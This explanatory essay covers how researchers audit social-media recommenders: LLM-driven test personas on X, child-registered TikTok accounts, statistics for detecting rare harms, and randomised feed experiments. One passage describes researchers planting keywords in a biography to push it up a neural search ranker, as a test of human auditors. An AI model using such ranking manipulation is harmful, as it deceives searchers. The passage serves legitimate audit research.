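Asterisks mark figures that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The large percentage increase in toxic posts is modest in absolute terms, from 3.9% of the feed to about 5.4%.

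When Bouchaud and Ramaciotti grouped the users in their simulation by political side, most of the tilt to the right turned out to be favour for each user's own side. On X, the ranked feed instead boosted right-leaning posts about equally for left- and right-leaning accounts, and did not boost left-leaning posts even for the left-leaning accounts. One possible reason for the difference is that the For You feed includes posts from accounts the user does not follow, which the simulation left out. X also influenced the newest-first baseline, because the test accounts had chosen whom to follow from X's own suggestions.

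Morosini and colleagues used the personas for a second experiment that a human volunteer could not take part in. They kept a persona's behaviour fixed and changed only what X could see, such as the age on the profile:

effect of a trait = average outcome with the changed profile − average outcome with the original profile

A 55-year-old and a 25-year-old differ in taste as well as age, so either could explain a difference between their feeds. Two test accounts with the same prompt should behave alike, so a difference between their feeds would come from their profiles. For each persona, twenty accounts kept the original profile, and three other groups of twenty had a different apparent age, gender or location.

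None of these changes had a statistically significant average effect across all the personas after correction for the number of tests. Within personas, 26 of 252 comparisons passed the usual 5% threshold, about twice as many as expected by chance, and joint tests detected some response for all six outcomes. If a change raises toxic content for one persona and lowers it for another, the two effects can cancel out in the average. The researchers call the within-persona analysis exploratory because a group of twenty accounts is small.

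How well GPT-4o imitates an American voter matters less for that experiment than for the table, because the experiment measures the difference between two results that both depend on the same imitation. If the model plays a progressive as someone who keeps engaging with outrageous posts, X will supply more of them, and the 80.3% will partly reflect GPT-4o's portrayal of progressives. The accounts were also new, and the researchers had instructed the model to take some action at least once every five posts. X rebuilt its recommender in January 2026, so these are measurements of the previous system.

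### Accounts posing as children

Academics have mostly used test accounts to study politics. Campaigners and journalists have more often used them to look for the harm that worries parents, but with fewer accounts and looser controls.

In December 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Harm, a campaign group, published an investigation of "looksmaxxing", an online trend for improving one's looks, sometimes through extreme diets and risky drugs. *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the group's researchers registered six TikTok accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, Britain and Ireland. To imitate anxiety about the body, they paused on and liked videos about appearance and muscle building. They recorded 6,781 recommended posts.

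The Center for Countering Digital Harm's *Protect Kids from Online Harm* reports that one TikTok test account received harmful looksmaxxing content within eight minutes and another received suicide or self-harm content within five. The group judged that by the second hour, one in four recommended posts broke TikTok's rules. After the researchers simulated worsening anxiety, the accounts received 19 times as many recommendations about suicide and self-harm.

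The five-minute finding needs no baseline, because if a platform's rules bar such videos from children, showing even one to an account registered to a 13-year-old is a failure, however unusual the account. The 19-fold increase is harder to interpret. It followed a change in the accounts' behaviour, which suggests that TikTok was responding to signs of distress, but it doesn't show how many posts were involved. A rise from 2 posts to 38 would give the same ratio as a rise from 50 to 950. The group is also campaigning for a law on children's safety online, and its own staff decided which posts broke the rules.

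Similar tests have looked for antisemitic material on Instagram. In November 2026 the Nexus Project, a watchdog, reported that Instagram's recommender promoted such material. Meta replied that the report contained "both factual inaccuracies and misrepresentations" and that antisemitic material had no place on its platforms. *I Created a Completely Fresh Instagram Account* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a subsequent test in which a journalist opened a single new account and searched for words such as "synagogue" and "rabbi". Within 20 minutes the home feed contained antisemitic conspiracy theories, and by the next day they filled it.

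Harrison Dupré, the journalist, liked nothing and followed nobody, and attributes the change to the neutral searches. But Harrison Dupré also tapped on some of the search results and scrolled through several accounts that were posting antisemitic material, and Instagram could have been responding to those visits. Running a second new account for an afternoon, making the same searches without opening anything, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

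## How many tests would it take to find a rare harm?

The campaigners investigating looksmaxxing needed only six test accounts to show that TikTok recommended self-harm videos to accounts registered to 13-year-old boys. If they had found no such videos, they would have learned almost nothing, because a test of six accounts would nearly always miss a harm that affects one user in a thousand.

### What a clean result rules out

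Suppose a harm affects a share p of users, and an auditor runs n independent tests on representative accounts. Each test misses the harm with probability 1 − p, so all of them miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean result leaves plausible:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If an audit runs n tests and finds no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm's true rate is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above this limit, fewer than one such audit in twenty would find nothing, which is what 95% confidence means here. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons who were reporting no complications. It works for samples above about 30.

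An audit that finds no harm in 1,000 accounts therefore cannot rule out a rate of 0.3%, which would mean 300,000 people harmed on a platform with 100 million users. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 accounts. The table applies the exact formula to audits of various sizes, as if each had looked for one harm and found none.

| Clean accounts | Highest rate not excluded | People among 100 million users |
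|---|---|---|
| 6 (the looksmaxxing investigation) | 39% | 39 million |
| 323 (the TikTok election audit) | 0.92% | 920,000 |
| 1,120 (the language-model personas on X) | 0.27% | 270,000 |
| 100,000 (the largest YouTube audit) | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 1,000 |

A clean result can still be good evidence about common harms. Kaur (2026) calculates how good in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, using a set of 520 chatbot test prompts. A clean run is about 14 times as likely if the true harm rate is 0.5% as it is if the rate is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

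The limits in the table also assume that a test detects the harm whenever it occurs. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of any "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked. If a test detects the harm only half the time, the limit doubles to 6/n.

The accounts may not be independent either. The 1,120 accounts on X shared 14 personas. In the worst case, if all 80 copies of each persona always received the same treatment, the accounts would count as only 14 tests, and finding no harm would not rule out rates of up to 19%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives a similar warning about testing detectors of AI-written text on documents that share an author or a prompt. It adds that the auditor must fix the number of tests in advance, because stopping when the results look good requires a different calculation.

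A lack of representative accounts is worse, because running more tests does not help. If an auditor's accounts all behave like contented adults, the auditor could run a million tests and learn nothing about what the system recommends to teenagers in crisis.

### Comparing two rates

Auditors often want to know whether a harm is more common under one feed than another. The standard approximation for the number of users needed in each group is:

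n ≈ 16 × p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ δ²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates and δ is their difference. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). To detect a rise from 1.0% to 1.2%, an auditor needs 16 × 0.011 × 0.989 ÷ 0.002², or roughly 43,500 users per group. A more exact version of the formula gives 42,700.

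If the harm is a hundred times rarer, detecting the same proportional rise, from 0.010% to 0.012%, takes about 4.4 million users per group. Even Twitter's long-running experiment, with nearly two million daily users on the newest-first timeline, would probably have been too small.

### When most alarms are false

Nobody can check that many feeds by hand, so auditors use software to label posts. Suppose that 0.1% of posts are harmful, and that a detector flags 95% of the harmful ones (its sensitivity) and passes 99% of the harmless ones (its specificity). In a million posts, it flags 950 of the 1,000 harmful ones, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Only about 9% of its alarms are correct:

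950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 0.087

Perfect sensitivity would raise this only to 9.1%, whereas a specificity of 99.9% would raise it to 49%. *The First Positive* (2022) gives a more extreme example, a test for a condition that affects one person in 250,000. One false positive per 13,000 people would reduce the share of alarms that are correct from 100% to 4.9%. By the rule of three, a trial on 13,000 healthy people that produced no false positives could not rule out a false-positive rate three times as high as that.

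False alarms also distort estimates of exposure. In the example, the detector flags 1.1% of posts, eleven times the true share of harmful posts. An auditor can subtract the expected false alarms, but a small error in the assumed false-alarm rate can make the corrected estimate badly wrong. If the detector wrongly flags 1.1% of harmless posts and the auditor assumes 1%, the corrected estimate is twice the true share.

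Human reviewers could read all 10,940 flagged posts and discard the false alarms, but they would learn nothing about the 50 harmful posts the detector missed. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves that labels from the selected items alone cannot give a useful upper limit on how much a filter has missed. To rule out 100 missed posts, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly chosen unflagged posts and find none harmful. Meta's researchers, for example, had to sample teenagers' feeds manually to find what the company's screening tools had missed.

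### Harm concentrated in a small group

An average can hide severe harm to a few people. Suppose a change to the ranking affects only one user in a thousand, raising their chance of seeing self-harm content from 1% to 21%. The platform-wide rate rises from 1.00% to 1.02%, and detecting that takes about 4 million users per group. If the auditor knew which users were affected and compared only them, about 40 per group would be enough. Ajarra and Basu (2026) note in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* that measures of fairness have a similar problem, because they barely respond to unequal treatment in a tiny part of the population.

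Finding the right group is hard because there are so many. Ten yes-or-no attributes, such as whether someone is under 18 or watches late at night, divide users into 1,024 groups, and twenty divide them into more than a million. Checking one attribute at a time isn't enough. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that selects all black men and all white women, and nobody else. If the population is evenly divided among the four combinations of race and sex, the classifier selects half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people. It therefore looks fair when race and sex are checked separately, even though it never selects a black woman.

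Testing every group at 5% significance produces false findings, about fifty for every thousand groups with no real difference. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. For a million groups, this raises the 1.96 in the sample-size formula to about 5.5, so each group needs only about five times as many users. Finding enough members of a small group is harder, since a random sample of a million users contains only about ten members of a group that makes up one in 100,000.

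Even with enough data, the search may take too much computation. Kearns and colleagues proved that checking a classifier across a rich collection of subgroups is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the problem of finding a rule that predicts some outcome slightly better than a constant guess, even if no rule predicts it well. If the classifier treats a group unusually, knowing who belongs to that group helps to predict the classifier's decisions, so finding the group amounts to finding such a rule.

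Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case, even for groups defined by simple combinations such as "female and under 18", so auditors shouldn't expect a fast method that always finds the worst-treated group. Real data can be easier than the worst case, and Kearns and colleagues successfully used ordinary regression to search a dataset with 18 protected attributes. But a badly treated group may still exist when such a shortcut finds nothing.

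### Getting more from each test

An auditor who suspects which users a harm affects can concentrate tests on them. Suppose the harm affects one user in 100,000, all of them among the 1% who watch dieting videos late at night. The rate in that group is one in 1,000, so about 3,000 test accounts with no sign of the harm would be enough to rule it out at that rate, instead of 300,000. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule of three to age and sex groups in drug trials in the same way. Stratified sampling takes a set number of tests from every group, which also protects the auditor against having suspected the wrong one.

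Auditors can also design tests to provoke the harm. Kaur considers a procedure that would produce a harmful response from 90% of dangerous systems and 10% of acceptable ones. A run with no harmful response is then nine times as likely from an acceptable system as from a dangerous one. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts would supply for a harm with a rate of one in 1,000. If the procedure produced a harmful response 90% of the time from both kinds of system, a run without one would be no evidence. A test account that searches obsessively for self-harm videos might find them on any platform, so the auditor needs to know how often it would find them on an acceptable one.

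Adaptive querying uses the answers so far to choose the next query. In *Active Fairness Auditing*, Yan and Zhang (2022) keep track of every model that could have given those answers, and choose queries that will narrow the list. They stop when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap between groups, even if the auditor still can't tell which model is the real one. Random sampling needs about 1/ε² queries to estimate a gap to within ε, so halving the error takes four times as many queries. For some simple classifiers, adaptive methods need a number of queries that grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. But the auditor must know what general type of model the company uses.

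Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *Audit Me If You Can*. They measured the gap between groups as the difference in how accurately the system ranked texts about each group. They trained two imitation models that both matched the answers received so far, one with the largest possible gap and the other with the smallest. They then queried the real system on the texts where the two disagreed most.

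| System audited | Permitted error | Queries with stratified sampling | Queries with adaptive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech detector, deliberately biased | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring professions from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, inferring professions from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

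The savings ranged from less than 1.5-fold to 41-fold, and were largest where the researchers had planted a severe bias and wanted a precise answer. Neither system was a recommender. Each query was a short text, whereas a query to TikTok might require a test account to watch videos for several days, and the auditor would have to wait for the result before choosing the next query. An error of 0.02 is also far too large to detect a harm that affects one user in 100,000. Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries helped more than deeper access to the model, but they were also estimating gaps between groups rather than looking for rare events.

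For rare events, complaints may be a better place to start, because they come from people who believe they have already been harmed. In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025) flag a group when its share of complaints exceeds a set multiple of its share of users. They tried this on American reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, after Covid-19 vaccination. Among 29 groups defined by age and sex, their tests flagged men aged 18 to 29 first, after 34 to 111 reports, depending on the method and the multiple. Correcting for the number of groups delayed the flag only slightly.

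The method depends on who complains. A group's members may be up to 1.25 times as likely as the average user to report a harm they experience. If the group's share of complaints is 1.75 times its share of users, Dai and colleagues can then conclude only that the group suffers the harm at least 1.4 times as often as the average user. A teenager absorbed in self-harm videos may never complain, although a parent might. Someone also has to combine the complaints, and many reporting systems do not, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025). An analyst also had to decide to look at myocarditis, perhaps prompted by doctors' published case studies.

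### Harms that nobody has defined

A larger sample cannot reveal a harm that the auditor never thought to count. An auditor who counted only rule violations on Instagram, for example, would have missed most of the body-focused posts, however many feeds they examined.

In *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, Cha (2026) argues that many audits assume harm can be specified in advance, is the same for everyone in a demographic group, and never changes. But a user might at first enjoy food suggestions drawn from their own culture and later find them stereotyping. Cha is writing about chatbots and considers recommenders easier to audit because they choose from existing items. Still, people can also react differently to the same recommended video, as with the film student and the grieving girl.

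Auditors can partly address this problem by letting users decide what counts as a harm. In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) held three workshops in which 21 people examined a search engine for Wikipedia. For the query "famous doctor", its neural ranking model scored a perfect 1.0 on a standard measure of relevance. Participants noticed that the doctors were mostly men and mostly European, which the measure did not account for. They also worried about how repeated exposure to Western sources would affect people's view of the world, which no score for a single query could measure.

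The same participants missed a fault that the researchers had planted. The researchers added the words "relevant", "true" and "Tylenol" to the biography of a woman called Helen Keaney, which moved the biography from 17th place into the top five results for "Tylenol", a brand of painkiller. Participants accepted the list as genuine and questioned the biography only after repeated prompting. Rezk and colleagues think the model's earlier good results had made people less critical.

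Open-ended workshops therefore seem better for suggesting what to measure than for checking whether a system is sound. Once someone has noticed that women are missing from the results, an auditor can count how often this happens across thousands of queries. But the suggestions depend on who takes part. Everyone in the search workshops was an adult who had answered an advertisement at a university, so a harm specific to 13-year-olds could easily have gone unmentioned. Cha also warns that a few participants can end up speaking for a whole community, and that asking marginalised users to identify harms gives them extra work.

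## What do real users' feeds and experiments show?

Real users have the long viewing histories that test accounts can only imitate, and they can say how a feed makes them feel. Researchers have collected records of what users saw, asked them about it, and altered their feeds to see how the changes affected them.

### Donated feeds

In late 2022, French researchers began a data donation project on Twitter. They used newspaper articles, radio programmes and Twitter advertisements to recruit volunteers to install Horus, a browser extension that recorded the tweets on their desktop screens. In return, the volunteers received a report on the political diversity of their feeds. The main analysis covered 463 people who were active in March and early April 2023.

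The researchers also collected tweets that the volunteers could have seen but didn't, from many of the accounts they followed. This gave a baseline:

amplification = (share of a group's tweets that appeared ÷ share of all followed accounts' tweets that appeared) − 1

Toxic tweets, such as insults and threats, made up about 2.2% of what the followed accounts published, and Twitter's feed amplified them by 48.7%. A volunteer who saw 1,000 tweets from those accounts would have seen about 33 toxic ones instead of 22. The volunteers were real people, unlike the language-model personas on X, so the result can't be an artifact of how a model simulates users. But the baseline covers only followed accounts. About 37% of the tweets in the volunteers' feeds came from accounts they didn't follow, and for those the researchers had no comparable pool of tweets that Twitter hadn't shown.

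People who answer a radio appeal for research volunteers are not typical users. For the 51 far-left volunteers, Twitter amplified the far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%. For the 33 centre-right volunteers, it played down like-minded accounts and amplified those further to the right by 88%. With so few people, the true figure for that amplification could plausibly be between 31% and 168%. Too few far-right users took part for the researchers to analyse them. Weighting can correct for a group that is underrepresented, but not for one that is almost absent. People absorbed in self-harm videos seem especially unlikely to volunteer.

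### Asking people about their own feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* recorded what was in users' feeds and asked them about it. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users through an online survey site. A browser extension collected the top ten tweets from each person's ranked timeline without showing them to the person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Each participant then rated all the tweets in shuffled order, without being told which timeline each came from.

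The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the newest ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much ratings normally vary). If ratings follow a bell curve, that is the distance from the 50th percentile to about the 68th. The ranked tweets also expressed more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24), and after reading them participants felt angrier (by 0.27) and thought worse of the other side (by 0.17).

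The findings only partly support the common defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. When asked whether they wanted to see more tweets like the ones shown, participants rated the ranked tweets slightly higher overall than the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated the ranked political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the newest political tweets.

The researchers used these ratings to build a third timeline. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, then selected the ten highest-scoring tweets. This timeline was less hostile, but almost entirely because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced those attacks too, without showing readers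 more tweets from their own side. Both versions drew on only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had already picked for engagement, so a platform that could choose from all its posts might do better.

These volunteers were unusual too, with 53% under 35 and 56% Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of the Twitter users in a national election survey. They reported their feelings straight after reading each tweet, so their answers can't show whether anyone still thought worse of the other party a week later.

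### Instagram's survey of bad experiences

A company can draw a random sample from all its users, which outsiders can't. Instagram did so in the summer of 2021 to find out how often people had 22 kinds of bad experience. Slides that later became a court exhibit show that each respondent answered questions about five of the 22, chosen at random, and said whether each had happened in the past seven days (Meta, 2024).

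More than half of respondents (51.6%) reported at least one of the five experiences they were asked about. The share was 54.1% at ages 13 to 15, 57.3% at 16 and 17, and 31.2% at 45 and over, though Instagram knew the ages of only the 67.5% who finished the survey. *7 Ways Meta is Harming Kids*, by the campaign group CCDH, treats all these experiences as harms, but the 22 kinds included seeing too many advertisements and having the app freeze. Answers to single questions are more informative. Instagram surveyed almost 240,000 people, according to the group, and 6.7% of those asked said they had seen someone harm themselves, or threaten to, in the past week. DigiBanglaTech's *Meta Survey Signals Safety Concerns for Teen Instagram Users* (2026), citing later court filings, put the figure at about 8% for users aged 13 to 15.

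Surveys can capture distressing posts that break no rule, which Meta's preferred measure, prevalence, cannot. Prevalence is views of rule-breaking content divided by all views. In 2021 a Meta executive put it at 0.05% for hate speech on Facebook, while 25.3% of Instagram's survey respondents said they had witnessed hate in the past week. Survey answers do contain errors, because people forget, misdate and misunderstand. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic" in a deposition, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026).

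Both figures could be accurate, although CCDH presents the small one as a way of hiding the problem. A harm can make up a tiny share of views and still reach a quarter of users every week. If 0.05% of views are hateful, someone who sees about 580 posts a week, or 83 a day, has about a 25% chance of seeing at least one hateful post that week. The two figures are harder to compare in practice, because they come from different platforms and use different definitions, and hateful posts probably cluster in some people's feeds.

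Neither figure isolates the recommender's effect. Of the people who had received unwanted sexual advances, 68.6% said this happened in direct messages, where feed ranking plays little part. Of those who had seen self-harm, 31.9% had seen it in the main feed or in stories (short-lived posts), and others had seen it elsewhere, such as in comments.

Instagram also put some of the questions to a "holdout" group of users, for whom it had withheld its community teams' recent changes. Users with the changes reported fewer disturbing images and less trouble posting than the holdout group did, but more worry about their data. The comparison covered only a few months' product changes, so it couldn't show how the feed as a whole affected people.

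### Why chance has to choose the feed

A comparison group is of little use if its members chose to be in it. In an X experiment in 2023, 24% of participants had already opted for the newest-first feed before it began. They were slightly older than the others, used X more for news, and more often had a degree (63% against 56%). If their politics had differed too, the feed might have had nothing to do with it:

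observed difference = effect of the feed + difference that would have existed anyway

Random assignment makes the last term zero on average, because a coin toss does not depend on age, education, or any other trait, measured or not. Without random assignment, Meta's researchers could not remove that term from their study of unhappy teenagers on Instagram.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 American election, Meta let academics randomise the feeds of consenting adults. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feed with a newest-first feed for some participants and left the others' feeds unchanged. The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December. It had about 23,000 participants on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram, according to Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the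 2020 Presidential Election* (2023).

People in the newest-first group spent much less time on the platforms. Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, reports that the share of content from untrustworthy sources in their Facebook feeds rose by more than two-thirds, while uncivil content fell by almost half. The share from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%.

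Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on users' affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other), disagreement over issues, or political knowledge. Two companion experiments on Facebook, one that removed reshared posts and another that cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, also did not detectably reduce polarisation.

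These results were fairly precise. Cunningham (2023), an economist, points out that all three estimated effects on affective polarisation were below 0.03 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. Average effects larger than about 0.06 are therefore unlikely. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) emphasised the lack of any detectable impact on polarisation, attitudes or beliefs.

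The experiment doesn't fully support that reading. The newest-first feed was less uncivil but also less trustworthy, so its benefits and harms may have cancelled out. According to Iyer, participants who lost the ranked feed also spent more time on TikTok and YouTube, so they were swapping one company's recommender for another's. The experiment lasted three months, but participants answered the survey questions after only about six weeks on average.

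### Sixty-three changes during the experiment

The control group's feed also changed. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes, which Meta called "break-glass" measures. They had compared the newest-first feed with a ranked feed that Meta had temporarily altered.

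Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to estimate how much this mattered. From election day, 3 November, until the following March, the untrustworthy share of news views on Facebook was about 24% lower than usual. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one, so for every 100 units of it in the newest-first feed, the ranked feed had about 59. Without a 24% reduction, the ranked feed would have had about 78, a gap of 22%, or roughly half the published figure.

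This comparison is rough because Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news sites, whereas Guess and colleagues counted posts from users with repeated reports against them. The periods also don't match exactly, and a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

The criticism applies more strongly to the findings about what people saw than to the findings about what they thought. The experiment had run for forty days by the election, and people typically answered the survey only a few days later, so much of what they had seen by then probably came from Facebook's ordinary ranking. But nobody outside Meta can check this, because the company has not published the timing of most of the changes.

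Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Two of them, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), later answered a related charge about Meta's influence. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, they agree that companies have too much power over access to data, but reject the claim that such research gave "industry partners control over the coding of variables". *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate, and that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency changes. There is some support for the criticism about classifiers. In the experiment on like-minded sources, for instance, a Facebook model predicted which participants were liberal and which were conservative.

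The academics' position is stronger on censorship. Princeton SPIA reports that Meta could reject a research design only on legal, privacy or feasibility grounds, and that the lead academic authors had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, a professor who observed the project throughout, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership* records that he also called it "independence by permission" and not a model to follow. Freedom to publish does not help much if the company can alter the control group without saying so.

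### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without needing X's permission. In 2023 X let users choose between the ranked For You feed and the newest-first Following feed, so the researchers randomly assigned people to one of the two and paid them to stay on it. The survey company YouGov recruited active American users, and 4,965 of them completed the final survey after about seven weeks.

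Before the experiment, 24% of participants used the newest-first feed and 76% used the ranked one, so the researchers could test both switching the algorithm on and switching it off. Some participants changed feeds, and the rest kept the one they had for comparison.

| Change, in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06* |
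| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04* |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00* |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01* |
| All political attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02* |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00* | 0.00* |

Asterisks mark figures that are statistically indistinguishable from zero. A shift of 0.12 would move someone from the middle of a bell curve to about the 55th percentile. Of the people who switched the algorithm on, 25.2% called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the newest-first feed. Neither switch had a detectable effect on wellbeing.

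A small sample can't explain why switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect, because that comparison included 3,759 people, while the one for switching it on included only 1,206. Gauthier and colleagues looked for an explanation in the accounts that people followed. The ranked feed showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the newest-first feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their newest-first feeds as well. By the end, conservative accounts' share of the newest-first feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched than for those who had not. The algorithm had therefore changed the feed that researchers compare it with.

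The same process explains why switching off did so little. Someone who has spent years on the ranked feed takes all the accounts it introduced them to into the newest-first feed:

effect of switching on = direct effect of ranking + effect of newly followed accounts

effect of switching off = −(direct effect of ranking)

As a made-up example, suppose that ranking itself shifts attitudes by 0.02 and the accounts users newly follow because of it shift them by 0.10. Switching the algorithm on would then shift attitudes by 0.12, but switching it off would shift them by only −0.02, because users would still follow those accounts. An experiment of this size would probably miss the smaller shift, and an auditor who ran only the second test would conclude that the algorithm had no effect on politics. Whether or not a conservative shift counts as a harm, the same mistake is possible with any effect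 that outlasts the ranking that caused it, such as a taste for extreme dieting advice.

Meta's 2020 experiment only switched the algorithm off, for people who already used the platforms. One would therefore expect its null result whether Facebook's ranking had never influenced anyone's politics or had done so years earlier. Gauthier and colleagues' experiment cannot show which is true of Facebook, because it was run on X, a different platform with a different mix of content.

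The researchers' explanation has some gaps. They could examine followed accounts for only 2,387 participants, and only 599 ran the browser extension that captured their feeds at the end. People who choose a newest-first feed may also react differently to a ranked one. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out personality differences. About 85% of participants said they mostly or always kept to their assigned feed. The estimates group everyone by assigned feed, whether or not they kept to it, so that those who switched could not bias the comparison. Estimates for only those who kept to their assigned feed were very similar.

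### Reranking a feed from outside

Comparing two whole feeds does not show which posts caused an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed one type of post and left the rest of the feed alone, again without the platform's help. Real-world experiments on platform features generally need the company's collaboration, which is rare (CSMaP, *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, 2025).

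Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their For You feed on X before it appeared. The extension sent the posts to the researchers' server, where a language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four signs counted as hostile. The server returned the reordered feed about three seconds later.

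In one experiment, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random group, which cut the group's exposure to them by 91%. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted extra hostile posts and raised exposure by 23%. The researchers had no access to X's stock of posts, so they took the extra ones from other participants' feeds. Both experiments ran in the summer of 2024, with three days of ordinary use followed by seven days of reranking.

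Participants rated the other party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of the long-term change in Americans' feelings toward the other party. Both margins of error come close to including zero (the warming could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees), but the two results are consistent. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

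Seeing fewer hostile posts also reduced the anger and sadness people reported when asked in the feed, but the researchers found no significant difference in emotions in the survey afterwards. They did not test how long the warmer feelings lasted.

Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found no change in affective polarisation on the same platform, possibly because they tested a smaller change. Removing nine-tenths of hostile posts is drastic, whereas X's newest-first feed still contains any hostile posts that followed accounts publish. Piccardi and colleagues showed that these posts can affect people, but not that X's ranking makes people more hostile overall.

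In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the method to Facebook, Reddit and X at once and ran it for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. They held a competition for ranking designs that might do some good, chose three entries and added two of their own. Their browser extension randomly assigned 9,386 people to one of the five designs or to the platforms' usual ranking. One design promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning, and another did the same while demoting insults and outrage. A third added news from credible sources. The other two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the parties and the other with posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.

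An election campaign can change everyone's feelings, so the researchers compared changes in the two groups:

effect = change in the reranked group − change in the control group

As an invented example, suppose the gap in warmth between the parties grew by 2.5 degrees in the control group and by 1 degree in the reranked group. The effect would be −1.5 degrees, which is about the measured effect for the five designs together. The study's broader index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations.

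Only three of the experiment's ten main outcomes, all named in advance, changed significantly. One was polarisation. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the time they spent there changed by less than half a minute a day, falling on Facebook and Reddit but rising on X. Wellbeing, news knowledge and support for partisan violence showed no significant effect. With ten tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one false finding in every two such experiments, so three in one experiment is more than chance would normally produce. The polarisation result is also more credible because it agrees with that of Piccardi and colleagues.

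| Experiment | Participants | Time with changed feed | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | 3 months | Ranked to newest-first | No detectable change |
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X | 7 weeks | Ranked to newest-first, or the reverse | No detectable change |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 on X | 7 days | Fewer or more hostile posts | Fell with fewer, rose with more |
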